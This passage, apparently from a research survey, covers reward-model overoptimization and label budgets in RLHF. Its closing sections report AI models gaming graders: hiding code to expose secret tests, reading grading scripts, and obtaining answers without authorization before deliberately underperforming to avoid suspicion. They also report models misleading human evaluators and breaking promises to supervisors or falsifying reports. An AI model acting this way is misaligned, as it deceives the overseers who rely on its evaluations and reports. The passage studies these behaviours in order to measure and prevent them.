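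They prove, for a closely related rule, that weighting by variance is no more likely than ordinary training to produce a policy worse than the starting one. The proof assumes independent, unbiased errors with known variances. They then trained 80 policies with each method for seven combinations of policy and reward. Only one combination used a real ensemble, with ten reward models to train GPT-2 and a larger reward model to judge it. In that combination, the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% with ordinary training to 5% with variance weighting, while the average reward did not change significantly.

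The other six combinations are weaker evidence. An AI judge gave each output a range of scores, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the "true" reward was the midpoint. This design made the errors unbiased, and penalizing variance works best when errors are unbiased. Even so, the failure rate fell only from 48% to 41% in one combination, though it fell from 36% to 7% in another. Ordinary training also seems to have improved these policies by less than a point on a 100-point scale, so the experiments provide little evidence about heavy optimization.

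Pan and colleagues proposed a related rule in June 2026 for group relative policy optimization, a common training algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the output's probability. The rule multiplies the advantage by a factor that shrinks as the output's prediction interval widens. Pan and colleagues didn't train any policies with the rule, so the argument for it is based mainly on its design.

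The paper's own example shows a weakness in that design. In a group of four answers, a good, brief answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. The mean is 9, so the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one has 1.66. If the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1, the new rule cuts the padded answer's advantage to about 0.40, but the good answer's becomes −0.22. The inflated score still raises the group mean, so training still discourages the good answer, slightly more than before. The rule also only weakens the effect of an uncertain high score, whereas a pessimistic reward can turn it into a low one.

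### The cost of too much pessimism

A strong enough penalty prevents overoptimization because it stops the policy from optimizing the reward. The policy then stays close to where it started and improves very little from the labels.

The last-layer formula gives the number of labels needed to avoid this. If people compare outputs that differ by one unit of a single feature, u along that feature is about 1/√n after n comparisons. A pessimistic policy will use the feature only if its estimated value exceeds b/√n, which requires about (b/value)² comparisons. With b = 2.5, a feature worth half a point needs about 25 comparisons, and one worth a tenth of a point needs about 625. A developer with 1,000 human labels can therefore get a few large improvements but not many small ones.

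The proxy reward can't show whether b is too high, because a stronger penalty lowers the penalized reward whether or not the policy improves. The developer can instead train policies with several values of b and have people compare their outputs with the starting policy's. If the policy trained with the smallest b beats the others, the penalty is probably too strong. Coste and colleagues found that a wide range of weights worked about equally well, so three or four values may be enough.

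Pessimism can also interfere with collecting labels. A policy that avoids uncertain outputs rarely writes them, so people rarely judge them and the uncertainty remains. Zhu and colleagues suggest doing the opposite when gathering data, by asking people to compare the pairs of outputs whose differences the existing labels cover worst. A developer can do both by training the policy on the pessimistic reward and drawing some of the outputs for labelling from a policy with a weaker penalty. If people like those outputs, the new labels reduce the uncertainty and the penalty shrinks.

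## Refreshing the reward model and deciding when to stop

In a long training run, the developer can keep extending the labels' coverage by labelling what the policy now writes and updating the reward model:

1. Train the policy against the reward model for a fixed number of steps.
2. Have people score a small random sample of its current outputs.
3. If the average human score has not fallen, go back to step 1.
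4. If it has fallen, pause, collect a larger batch of labels on current outputs and update the reward model.
5. Resume training, and end the run when refreshes stop bringing improvement.

This loop uses human labels both to teach the reward model and to check the policy, and the checks can easily cost more.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

The clearest early evidence for refreshing the reward model comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games using up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. The clips covered less than 1% of what the agents did. In most runs, a program with access to the game score labeled the comparisons instead of a human. It provided 500 labels before training and the rest during training, with about half of those in the first quarter of the run.

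They then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had the advantage of a fully trained reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it exploited loopholes in the reward model and its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed.

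The frozen reward models had learned from as many labels, but none covered the new agent's behaviour. When labelling continued, the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. Scores still dropped temporarily in some of those runs, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton, who found no benefit from targeting in their query-selection experiment, also tested the whole loop on two writing tasks. In the first, the same story task, Qwen3-8B was the policy and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert critiqued each output, then scored it from 0 to 100. The reward model was a second copy of the small model, prompted or trained to grade like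 the expert.

To set a ceiling for comparison, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. They stopped training when the outputs became too repetitive, by which point the average score had risen by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table gives the share of that gain each method achieved and how many times fewer expert samples it used.

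| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's own grades, no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback improves the policy's prompt, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Expert feedback in the grader's prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on small batches | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on large batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

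Even the first row depends partly on the expert. Training on the small model's own grades soon led to overoptimization, so Ye and Benton had the expert evaluate the policy every 50 to 100 steps and reported the last result before performance declined.

For the prompting methods, a strong model read 10 of the expert's critiques and wrote a grading rubric. Ye and Benton produced 20 rubrics this way for stories and 10 for plans, kept the three whose grades correlated best with the expert's, and averaged their grades. The policy then trained 50 steps at a time, with a check on 100 outputs after each stretch. Most of the gain came early, and refreshing the rubric again added little. For plans, the rubrics did no better than the small model's own grades. Putting complete graded examples in the prompt mostly made overoptimization happen faster, although giving each story topic its own examples recovered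 about 35% of the gain with 5,000 expert samples.

The run used very few of the expert's labels to teach the grader. Writing a story rubric took 10 graded stories, choosing among the 20 rubrics took 800, and each check took another 100. In total, the run used about 3,000 graded stories.

Fine-tuned graders used more labels but stayed reliable much longer. For stories, the version with the fewest labels began with 3,000 graded outputs and added 1,500 every 500 training steps. The version with the most began with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. For plans, starting with 3,000 and adding 1,500 every 250 steps was enough to recover the whole gain. These graders were robust enough that Ye and Benton refreshed them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a decline. However, fine-tuning on too small a first batch of stories initially lowered the grader's correlation with the expert.

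The results come from one or two runs per method, and the expert model both gave the feedback and measured the outcome. They show how little feedback a developer needs to reproduce one strong model's preferences, which are probably more consistent than those of a group of people.

### Why critiques held up better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model to predict only the expert's scores, with as many samples as the fine-tuned version that used the most. Each refresh restored the correlation with the expert, but the policy overoptimized within 200 steps, and the correlation had dropped again a few hundred steps after the refresh.

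A likely reason is that many rules fit the same scores. Suppose the best stories are vivid and also long. A model that learns only from scores can fit them with vividness, length or a mixture, and the policy will exploit length if that is easier. A critique that praises one description and never mentions length makes the length rule much less plausible. It also shows the grader what to look for in stories unlike the ones it has seen.

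In support of this explanation, a grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. But the critique-trained graders also reasoned in text before scoring, while the score-only model produced a number in a single pass, so the reasoning itself may have made them more robust. Ye and Benton don't report a grader that reasons but learns only from scores, which would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training on critiques.

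Writing a critique also takes a person much longer than giving a score. If a critique takes ten minutes and a score takes two, using one-fifth as many samples saves no time.

### Where to resume after a decline

Refreshing the reward model may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of labelling and training with small models. In each round, a larger gold model labelled pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions. Restarting every round from the original policy was the most robust. Policies carried over from the previous round could not recover once they had overoptimized. Starting from a point between the old and new policies led to steady improvement but never matched restarting from the original.

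Wolf and colleagues also found that training the reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest labels or a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. This was at least partly because the reward model had up to four times as much data. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

A developer should therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy, during the run. Outputs from the declining policy are worth labelling because the reward model scores some of them wrongly, but training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the decline, or from the start.

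A restart works only if the refreshed reward model can guide a new policy through all of training. In the story task, Ye and Benton's graders could do this after one or two refreshes, but the initial grader, trained only on the starting policy's stories, could not. All of the graders had correlated about equally well with the expert on stories from near the start of training, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps.

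A restart can also fail, as it did with the Atari agents and in a more recent experiment. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent reviewed the reward system every five training steps and revised it when it found a fault. A role-playing policy trained this way improved from 60.9 to 65.7, but a new policy trained on the final reward system from the start scored only 60.6.

Li and colleagues used no human labels for the revisions and measured the results with AI judges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) keeps some human grounding by updating its reward model for critiques on the data with human feedback before using it to score the rest, in each training iteration.

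### How judges age

A reward model can also become less accurate even when the policy isn't exploiting it. As a policy improves, its outputs become closer in quality, and *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that reward models and AI judges are less reliable on such close comparisons.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this ageing on mathematics problems with known answers. They trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and tested them on answers from models that solved 42–50%. Every judge was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' answers.

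Part of the drop may reflect subtler mistakes in the stronger models' answers. But judges trained on those answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on them, so old training data also contributed. Retraining from scratch was mostly unnecessary. For judges trained with DPO, further training on the new answers closed about half of this gap for one model and nearly all of it for two others.

Most judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10 points. A reward model's accuracy on its training prompts is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on other prompts, even when the outputs are new. Checks should use prompts the reward model has never trained on.

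### Can correlation predict a decline?

A drop in human scores shows a problem only after it has occurred. Ye and Benton looked for an earlier warning in the correlation between the reward model's scores and the expert's. Let R(x, y) be the expert's score and J the policy's average expert score:

J = average over prompts of Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. Let A(x, y) be the advantage, which is the reward model's score for an output minus its average score for that prompt. Suppose one small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage:

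Δπ(y|x) ≈ η · π(y|x) · A(x, y)

Here η is the size of the step. Substituting this into J gives

ΔJ ≈ η · average of A(x, y) · R(x, y)

The advantages for each prompt average zero, so subtracting the prompt's average from R doesn't change the right-hand side, which is therefore η times the covariance between the two scores for outputs to the same prompt. For any one prompt, this covariance has the same sign as the correlation, so a small step should help if the correlation is positive and do harm if it is negative.

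The correlation helped Ye and Benton choose between similar graders, but the argument failed as a forecast because it overwhelmingly predicted improvement, even while the expert's scores were falling. At one point in a run, a gradient-based estimate did predict a decline, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suggest that performance can drop suddenly because a policy may quickly become incoherent, start making things up or write far too much.

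A decline can follow a high correlation. Suppose the reward model and the expert agree on 999 of every 1,000 outputs, scoring half of them +1 (good) and half −1 (poor). The remaining output is an exploit, which the reward model scores +5 and the expert scores −10. The correlation between their scores is 0.89 overall, but in a random sample of 100 outputs it will usually be exactly 1, because about nine in ten such samples contain no exploit.

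Now suppose training multiplies each output's probability by e^(t · reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, with t increasing during training. The average expert score rises from about zero to a peak of 0.36 at t = 0.58, when exploits make up 1.5% of the outputs. By t = 1 they make up 9%, and the average is −0.18. With this form of training, the covariance on current outputs reaches zero exactly at the peak, so a precise measurement of it would show when to stop. But even at the peak, a sample of 100 outputs has a 21% chance of containing no exploits.

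Ye and Benton found that measuring the correlation precisely takes about 1,000 samples. With n independent outputs, the standard error of a correlation ρ is about (1 − ρ²)/√n. For a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.09 with 100 outputs and 0.03 with 1,000. Their rubrics differed by about 0.1 in either direction, so 100 labels would not have been enough to rank them. A developer can measure the correlation during a refresh without collecting extra labels, by comparing the old reward model's scores with the new human labels before retraining. This works only if people score several outputs for each prompt.

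Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that also holds for large changes to the policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the outputs of some base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The quantity χ² measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. For a policy that keeps only the best 1 in n of the base policy's outputs, χ² is n − 1. With r = 0.8 and a normally distributed proxy reward, keeping the best half of the outputs gives a proxy gain of 0.80, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. Keeping the best tenth gives a proxy gain of 1.76, but the subtracted term is 1.80, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Even when the correlation is high, the guarantee covers only a short stretch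 of training, after which the developer has to measure the correlation again on the current policy.

### Stopping rules

A developer who can bound the reward model's error could in principle stop before the true reward falls, without any labels during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each reward function as a direction in a space of possible behaviours and assumes that the angle between the proxy (here, the reward model) and the true reward is at most θ. If φ is the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is moving the policy, then the angle between that movement and the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward therefore cannot fall while φ + θ is below 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ > sin θ. The developer can calculate cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it is the proxy's gain per unit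 of movement divided by the largest possible gain per unit. With θ = 30°, training should stop when the gain per unit of movement falls below half of its maximum.

In small simulated environments, the true reward fell in 19% of ordinary runs and never under this rule. But the rule often stopped too soon, which lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which would be very difficult to obtain for a language model. Bounding θ may also require trusted labels.

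*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses a more practical trigger, updating its grading rubrics when the reward stays saturated. During saturation, outputs for the same prompt get nearly equal scores, so the policy has little to learn from them. The trigger requires no human labels, but it would miss an exploit that the reward model scores well above other outputs.

Regular human checks are therefore still necessary, and the developer has to decide how large a drop should stop training. Suppose scores vary between outputs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 outputs per check, the difference between two checks has a standard error of 1.4 points. If any drop larger than that stops training, a policy whose quality isn't changing has a 16% chance of a false alarm at each check, and at least an 80% chance of a false alarm at some point in ten checks. Doubling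 the threshold to 2.8 points reduces the chance over ten checks to about 20%, but a check would miss a real drop of 2.8 points half the time.

The lower threshold is usually better, because a false alarm only brings a refresh forward, while a missed decline can ruin the policy. Using the same prompts at every check reduces the noise. The developer should also compare each result with the best earlier one, because comparing it only with the previous result might never trigger an alarm for a policy that loses one point per check.

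### What a clean audit can show

When training ends, people can audit a random sample of the final policy's outputs for serious failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when np = 3, so finding no failures in n outputs rules out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If none of 500 labels shows a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%, so a policy that answers a million questions a day could still fail 6,000 times. One failure among the 500 raises the limit to about 0.9%, and two raise it to about 1.3%. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the limit after an audit that finds none doubles to 1.2%.

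The result applies only to the audited policy and to prompts like those in the sample. Further training can make a rare failure common, so a policy that has trained since its audit needs a new audit. The audit also needs fresh labels, because a checkpoint chosen for its results on earlier checks may have done well on them partly by luck. Auditing policies until one passes also weakens the audit. A policy with a failure rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of passing, but if the developer audits five such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

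### Dividing 10,000 labels

The cheapest fine-tuning schedule for stories suggests a starting point for a developer with 10,000 human labels and a run of 2,000 steps:

| Use | Labels | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 3,000 | Before training |
| Three refreshes | 4,500 | 1,500 after every 500 steps |
| Twenty checks | 2,000 | 100 after every 100 steps |
| Final audit | 500 | Once, on the finished policy |

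The numbers of training labels come from one task with a model as the expert, so a developer should adjust them after the first refresh. If the old reward model's scores still correlate well with the new labels, the next refresh can be smaller or later. If the correlation has dropped sharply, refreshes should come sooner. The developer can use labels from the checks in the next refresh after the checks are done, but should never train on the audit labels.

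The size of the audit depends on which failures matter. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 clean labels, and the extra 2,500 would use more than half of the refresh budget. A debiased estimate that also uses an AI judge can make the regular checks more precise.

With only 1,000 labels, fine-tuning on critiques is risky, and putting a rubric in the grader's prompt is safer. The developer could use 200 labels to write and compare rubrics, 500 for five checks and 300 for the audit. That is enough to discard the worst rubrics and notice a large decline, and an audit that found no failures would rule out failure rates above 1%.

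## How the main failures change as the human share shrinks

A developer with only 1,000 human labels can usually buy 100,000 AI labels, which then supply almost all the evidence behind the reward. Most of the resulting failures also occur when training on human preferences, where policies have padded their summaries and copied text. These failures become more systematic and harder to see as the human share shrinks. Two other failures may be of a new kind. A policy that supplies its own labels can reinforce its own wrong answers, and a policy trained mostly by automated graders may learn to make satisfying the grader its goal.

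### From random error to bias

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer one style of answer to another, and the true rate is close to one half. With 500 human labels, the standard error is 0.5/√500, or about 0.022. An AI judge then labels another 49,500 pairs, but its rate is 0.05 too high. Pooling all the labels cuts the standard error to about 0.002 but introduces a bias of 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The total error in the table is the root mean square error, which combines the standard error and the bias.

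| AI labels added to 500 human labels | Human share | Sampling error | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 4,500 | 10% | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| 49,500 | 1% | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The pooled estimate is more than twice as far off as the estimate from the human labels alone. The first 56 or so AI labels reduce the total error by about 3%, but the benefit is gone by 125, and every further label makes the estimate worse.

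With very few human labels, the biased judge is still more accurate than the labels' average. The error from n human labels is 0.5/√n, so they beat a judge that is off by 0.05 only when n exceeds 100. The break-even point is 625 labels for a judge that is off by 0.02 and 2,500 for one that is off by 0.01. A developer who knew the rough size of the bias but not its direction could lower the error to 0.020 by giving the judge's average a weight of about one sixth, compared with 99% under pooling. Debiasing does better if people and the judge have scored some of the same outputs.

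Random error also gives the policy mistakes to exploit, but these differ between samples of labels, so a second sample would expose many of them. It would not expose a judge's bias, which is the same in every sample.

### Which of a judge's preferences reach the policy

A judge may favour long answers, answers in a certain position, or answers in its own style. These preferences can steer training only when the policy controls the feature the judge favours.

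The policy usually can't control the position in which its answer appears. Qwen 3 8B, one of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, chose the same position 69% of the time. If its other choices were evenly split, position alone decided 38% of its verdicts. When the developer randomizes the order, those verdicts become random. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of the remaining verdicts, overall agreement is 69%. The labels are noisier, but they don't push the policy in any direction. If the policy's answer always comes first, however, the bias inflates its win rate.

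A policy can control the length of its responses, and the preference for longer ones predates AI judges. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries doubled in length under reward models trained on human preferences. An AI judge may favor length more or less than people do, and its preference increasingly determines the reward as the human share falls.

A judge's preference for its own style is harder to detect because the same judge often evaluates the result. With the fewest clean labels, Xia and colleagues' debiased policy gained more in Claude Haiku's evaluation than in a GPT model's. Haiku had supplied those labels, so the policy may have learned something specific to Haiku, though the margins of error were wide.

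Two recent works help predict which preferences will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average into a selection term, the covariance between the trait and success, and a transmission term. For a small training step, the selection term has the same form as the covariance formula that Ye and Benton used to forecast an expert's score, with the trait in place of the score. In one test, researchers trained a policy on grade-school mathematics for 20 steps and tracked three of its internal features. Each feature's initial correlation with the reward predicted the direction of its change but not the size.

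Before training begins, a developer can take 500 outputs that both people and the judge have scored and measure how strongly length correlates with each set of scores. If the correlation is 0.30 for the judge and 0.05 for people, with standard errors of about 0.045, the policy will probably drift towards longer outputs even though people show little preference for length. The developer can use the same outputs to test for lists, flattery or any other trait that a program can count. The forecast holds only for a short stretch of training, because the correlations can change as the policy does.

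The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, adds the starting frequency of a behaviour. If a fraction f of outputs show the behaviour and their average advantage is Ā, each batch raises the behaviour's log-weight by

Δθ = κη · f · Ā

Here κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose a fraction f of outputs show the behaviour and score g standard deviations above the others. The average output is then fg above the others, so outputs with the behaviour have an advantage of (1 − f)g over the average. The push is therefore proportional to f(1 − f)g. This product is 0.0099g for a behaviour in 1% of outputs and 0.25g for one in half of outputs, about 25 times as much for the same g.

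If the judge's preference stays constant and the other outputs lose weight by the same rule, a behaviour that starts at 1% of outputs stays below 2% for nearly half the time it takes to reach 50%, and below 10% for 88% of that time. A quirk that the judge rewards can therefore look harmless for most of a run and then become dominant within a few checks.

### Errors that raise no disagreement

The first table also shows why ensembles become less useful under dilution. Five reward models, each trained on its own 500 human labels, give estimates that differ by about 0.022, the sampling error. Adding 49,500 labels from the same judge to each model's training data cuts this disagreement by 90%, to about 0.002, but more than doubles every model's error, to 0.05.

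Adding different judges may not help either, because judges that lack the same information will often make the same mistake. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what a judge was shown. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs, but flagged it when it could also read the passages. A policy trained on verdicts like the first three could learn to say that information is missing whether or not it is.

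Giving judges the source improved their accuracy far more than using a more expensive judge did. Kumar and colleagues tested how well three judges, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, could tell whether a source supported a claim. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

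Revising answers on feedback from a poorly informed judge can also make them worse. On a test of instruction following, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints, but its revisions met only 70% when the judge hadn't seen any of the task, and the loss grew with each round. Telling the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the original 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the unmet constraints raised it to 90%. The damage was nearly as large in a less extreme condition, where the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. In these experiments the model revised its answers, but no policy was trained. Training on such a judge could have a more lasting effect, since the policy would carry the judge's errors into every later answer.

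The remedy is to show the judge the source, and the most relevant 11% of it was enough to keep 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. People also need to see the source when they label. Otherwise they will miss the same errors as the judge, and comparing their labels with the judge's will not reveal its bias.

### Rare harms

A harm that affects 0.1% of outputs will appear about five times in a random sample of 5,000 human-labeled outputs. In a sample of 500, there is a 61% chance that it won't appear. If it doesn't, a reward model can't learn from those labels that people object to the harm. An audit of 500 outputs may well miss it too.

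The AI labels can make this better or worse. Among 49,500 AI-labelled outputs, about 50 will show the harm. If the judge detects the harm, those 50 labels are the reward model's best evidence of it, so dilution has improved coverage. If the judge rates the harmful outputs as good, those labels train the reward model to do the same.

To find out which, the developer needs examples of the harm. Finding 50 by random sampling would take about 50,000 human labels. It takes much less work to have people write or collect 50 examples and run the judge on them. If the judge flags 45, its detection rate is about 90%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Examples that people write may be more obvious than the ones a policy produces, so the detection rate on the policy's outputs could be lower.

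A judge that passes this test can help people find real cases by flagging outputs for them to check. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of the 49,500 outputs, it flags about 539, and 45 of those are harmful. A random sample of the same size would probably contain one harmful output or none. This method can't find harms that nobody has thought to test for, which is one reason to keep some of the human labels random.

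### When the majority answer sets the reward

If the policy's own answers determine the reward, the standard for a correct answer changes as the policy trains, whereas a biased judge at least stays the same. In the simplest version, the policy answers a question several times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every output with that answer earns a reward.

If the policy gets a question right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the wrong answer wins a vote among nine attempts 73% of the time, so training usually makes it more common. Once the policy gives that answer 70% of the time, it wins the vote 90% of the time. A question that the policy starts out getting right 60% of the time moves towards the correct answer instead. Average accuracy can therefore improve at first if the policy is right more often than wrong on most questions. Agreement among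 attempts rises in both cases, so the reward can't show which questions are getting worse.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, tested whether a few labelled problems can steady this kind of training. The labels were verified answers to mathematics problems. For problems without labels, their method, TraPO, still uses the majority vote, but it trains only on problems whose progress resembles that of the labelled ones:

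1. Train on the labelled problems alone for a few passes, while recording how the policy does on all problems.
2. For each labelled problem, track the share of attempts that are correct. For each unlabelled one, track the share that match the majority answer.
3. Average the histories of the labelled problems and measure how similar each unlabelled history is to that average.
4. Train on the labelled problems and on the unlabelled ones with the most similar histories. Add the chosen histories to the reference set and repeat.

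The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 19.0 before training.

| Training | Verified answers | Unlabelled problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best self-labelling method | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3 |
| Verified answers only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4 |
| Verified answers plus majority vote | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2 |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6 |
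| Verified answers only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1 |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6 |
| Verified answers only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5 |

A thousand verified answers did slightly better than 45,000 self-labelled problems. Simply mixing labelled and majority-vote problems gave no benefit over the verified answers alone, so most of TraPO's gain came from filtering the unlabelled problems. With 4,000 verified answers, it matched training on all 45,000. (The abstract says it won on all benchmarks, but it scored lower on two of the six, AIME 2024 and AMC.)

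The clearest evidence on stability comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Self-labelled training collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving much as training on verified answers did. Yang and colleagues don't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the filter in their account of that run.

The filter compares agreement on unlabelled problems with correctness on labelled ones, so it will pass a wrong answer that gains votes at the usual pace. It still worked on average, since problems with histories more similar to those of the labelled problems had more accurate answers. Results were best with the 30% of problems whose histories were most similar.

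These findings may not carry over to human preferences. A quarter of TraPO's problems had labels, a far larger share than in most preference training, and each label was exact. Essays also have no majority answer, so a policy has to grade its own essays instead of counting votes. A policy that grades its own work doesn't always collapse. When Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues had Qwen grade its answers against a written specification and rubrics, misaligned behaviour fell sharply in a very different test. One likely reason is that the specification stayed fixed while the policy changed.

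### Misleading people and exploiting graders

Models can also learn to exploit human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems.

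Exploits of automated graders look different because a program's weaknesses lie in how it is built. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects recent cases. During a safety evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 searched for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of samples on some tests. The two kinds of exploit can occur together. Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without authorization, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

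A fixed grader is easier to exploit than a varied group of people. Suppose a policy can try 20 tricks, and each would fool a randomly chosen person 30% of the time. Each trick then earns an average reward of 0.3, less than the 0.6 earned by an honest answer that 60% of people approve of. If one fixed grader replaces the people, each trick might instead have a 30% chance of fooling it every time and a 70% chance of never fooling it. The chance that at least one trick works every time is then 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. Training will favour that trick over the honest answer once the policy has tried it.

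The calculation makes people look better than they are, because they share weaknesses such as a liking for confident prose. It also applies to any fixed reward model, including one trained entirely on human labels. The 2019 style experiments already trained a policy against such a model, so AI judges didn't introduce the problem. Each further source of fixed model-made reward adds another grader to exploit, and fewer human labels leave fewer chances to notice the exploitation.

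### Learning to please the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, where a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. A program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles for points was reward hacking, because it exploited a flaw in its reward even though it had no concept of reward. A model that considers faking a test result, and refrains only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behaviour looks exactly as the developer intended, so ordinary tests can't reveal the motive.

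Højmark and colleagues make the motive visible by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy reads documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks. If R is the share of programs written in a given style, the gap is

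logit R(grader prefers the style, users oppose it) − logit R(users prefer the style, grader opposes it)

The logit of a rate p is log [p/(1 − p)]. A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The documents describe only what each party rewards and never show a model complying, so the model can't copy an example. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and the company's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

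They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or European law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

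The most worrying result comes from a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The gap between the two conditions thus grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 logits. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, so it already behaved much as if the grader rewarded finishing. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

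Training that directly rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models that learned to edit the tests used to grade them. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the main o3 result on the open model Olmo 3. It compared versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not find the increase seen in o3. One failed replication doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or the training.

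One proposed explanation is the variety of the training tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

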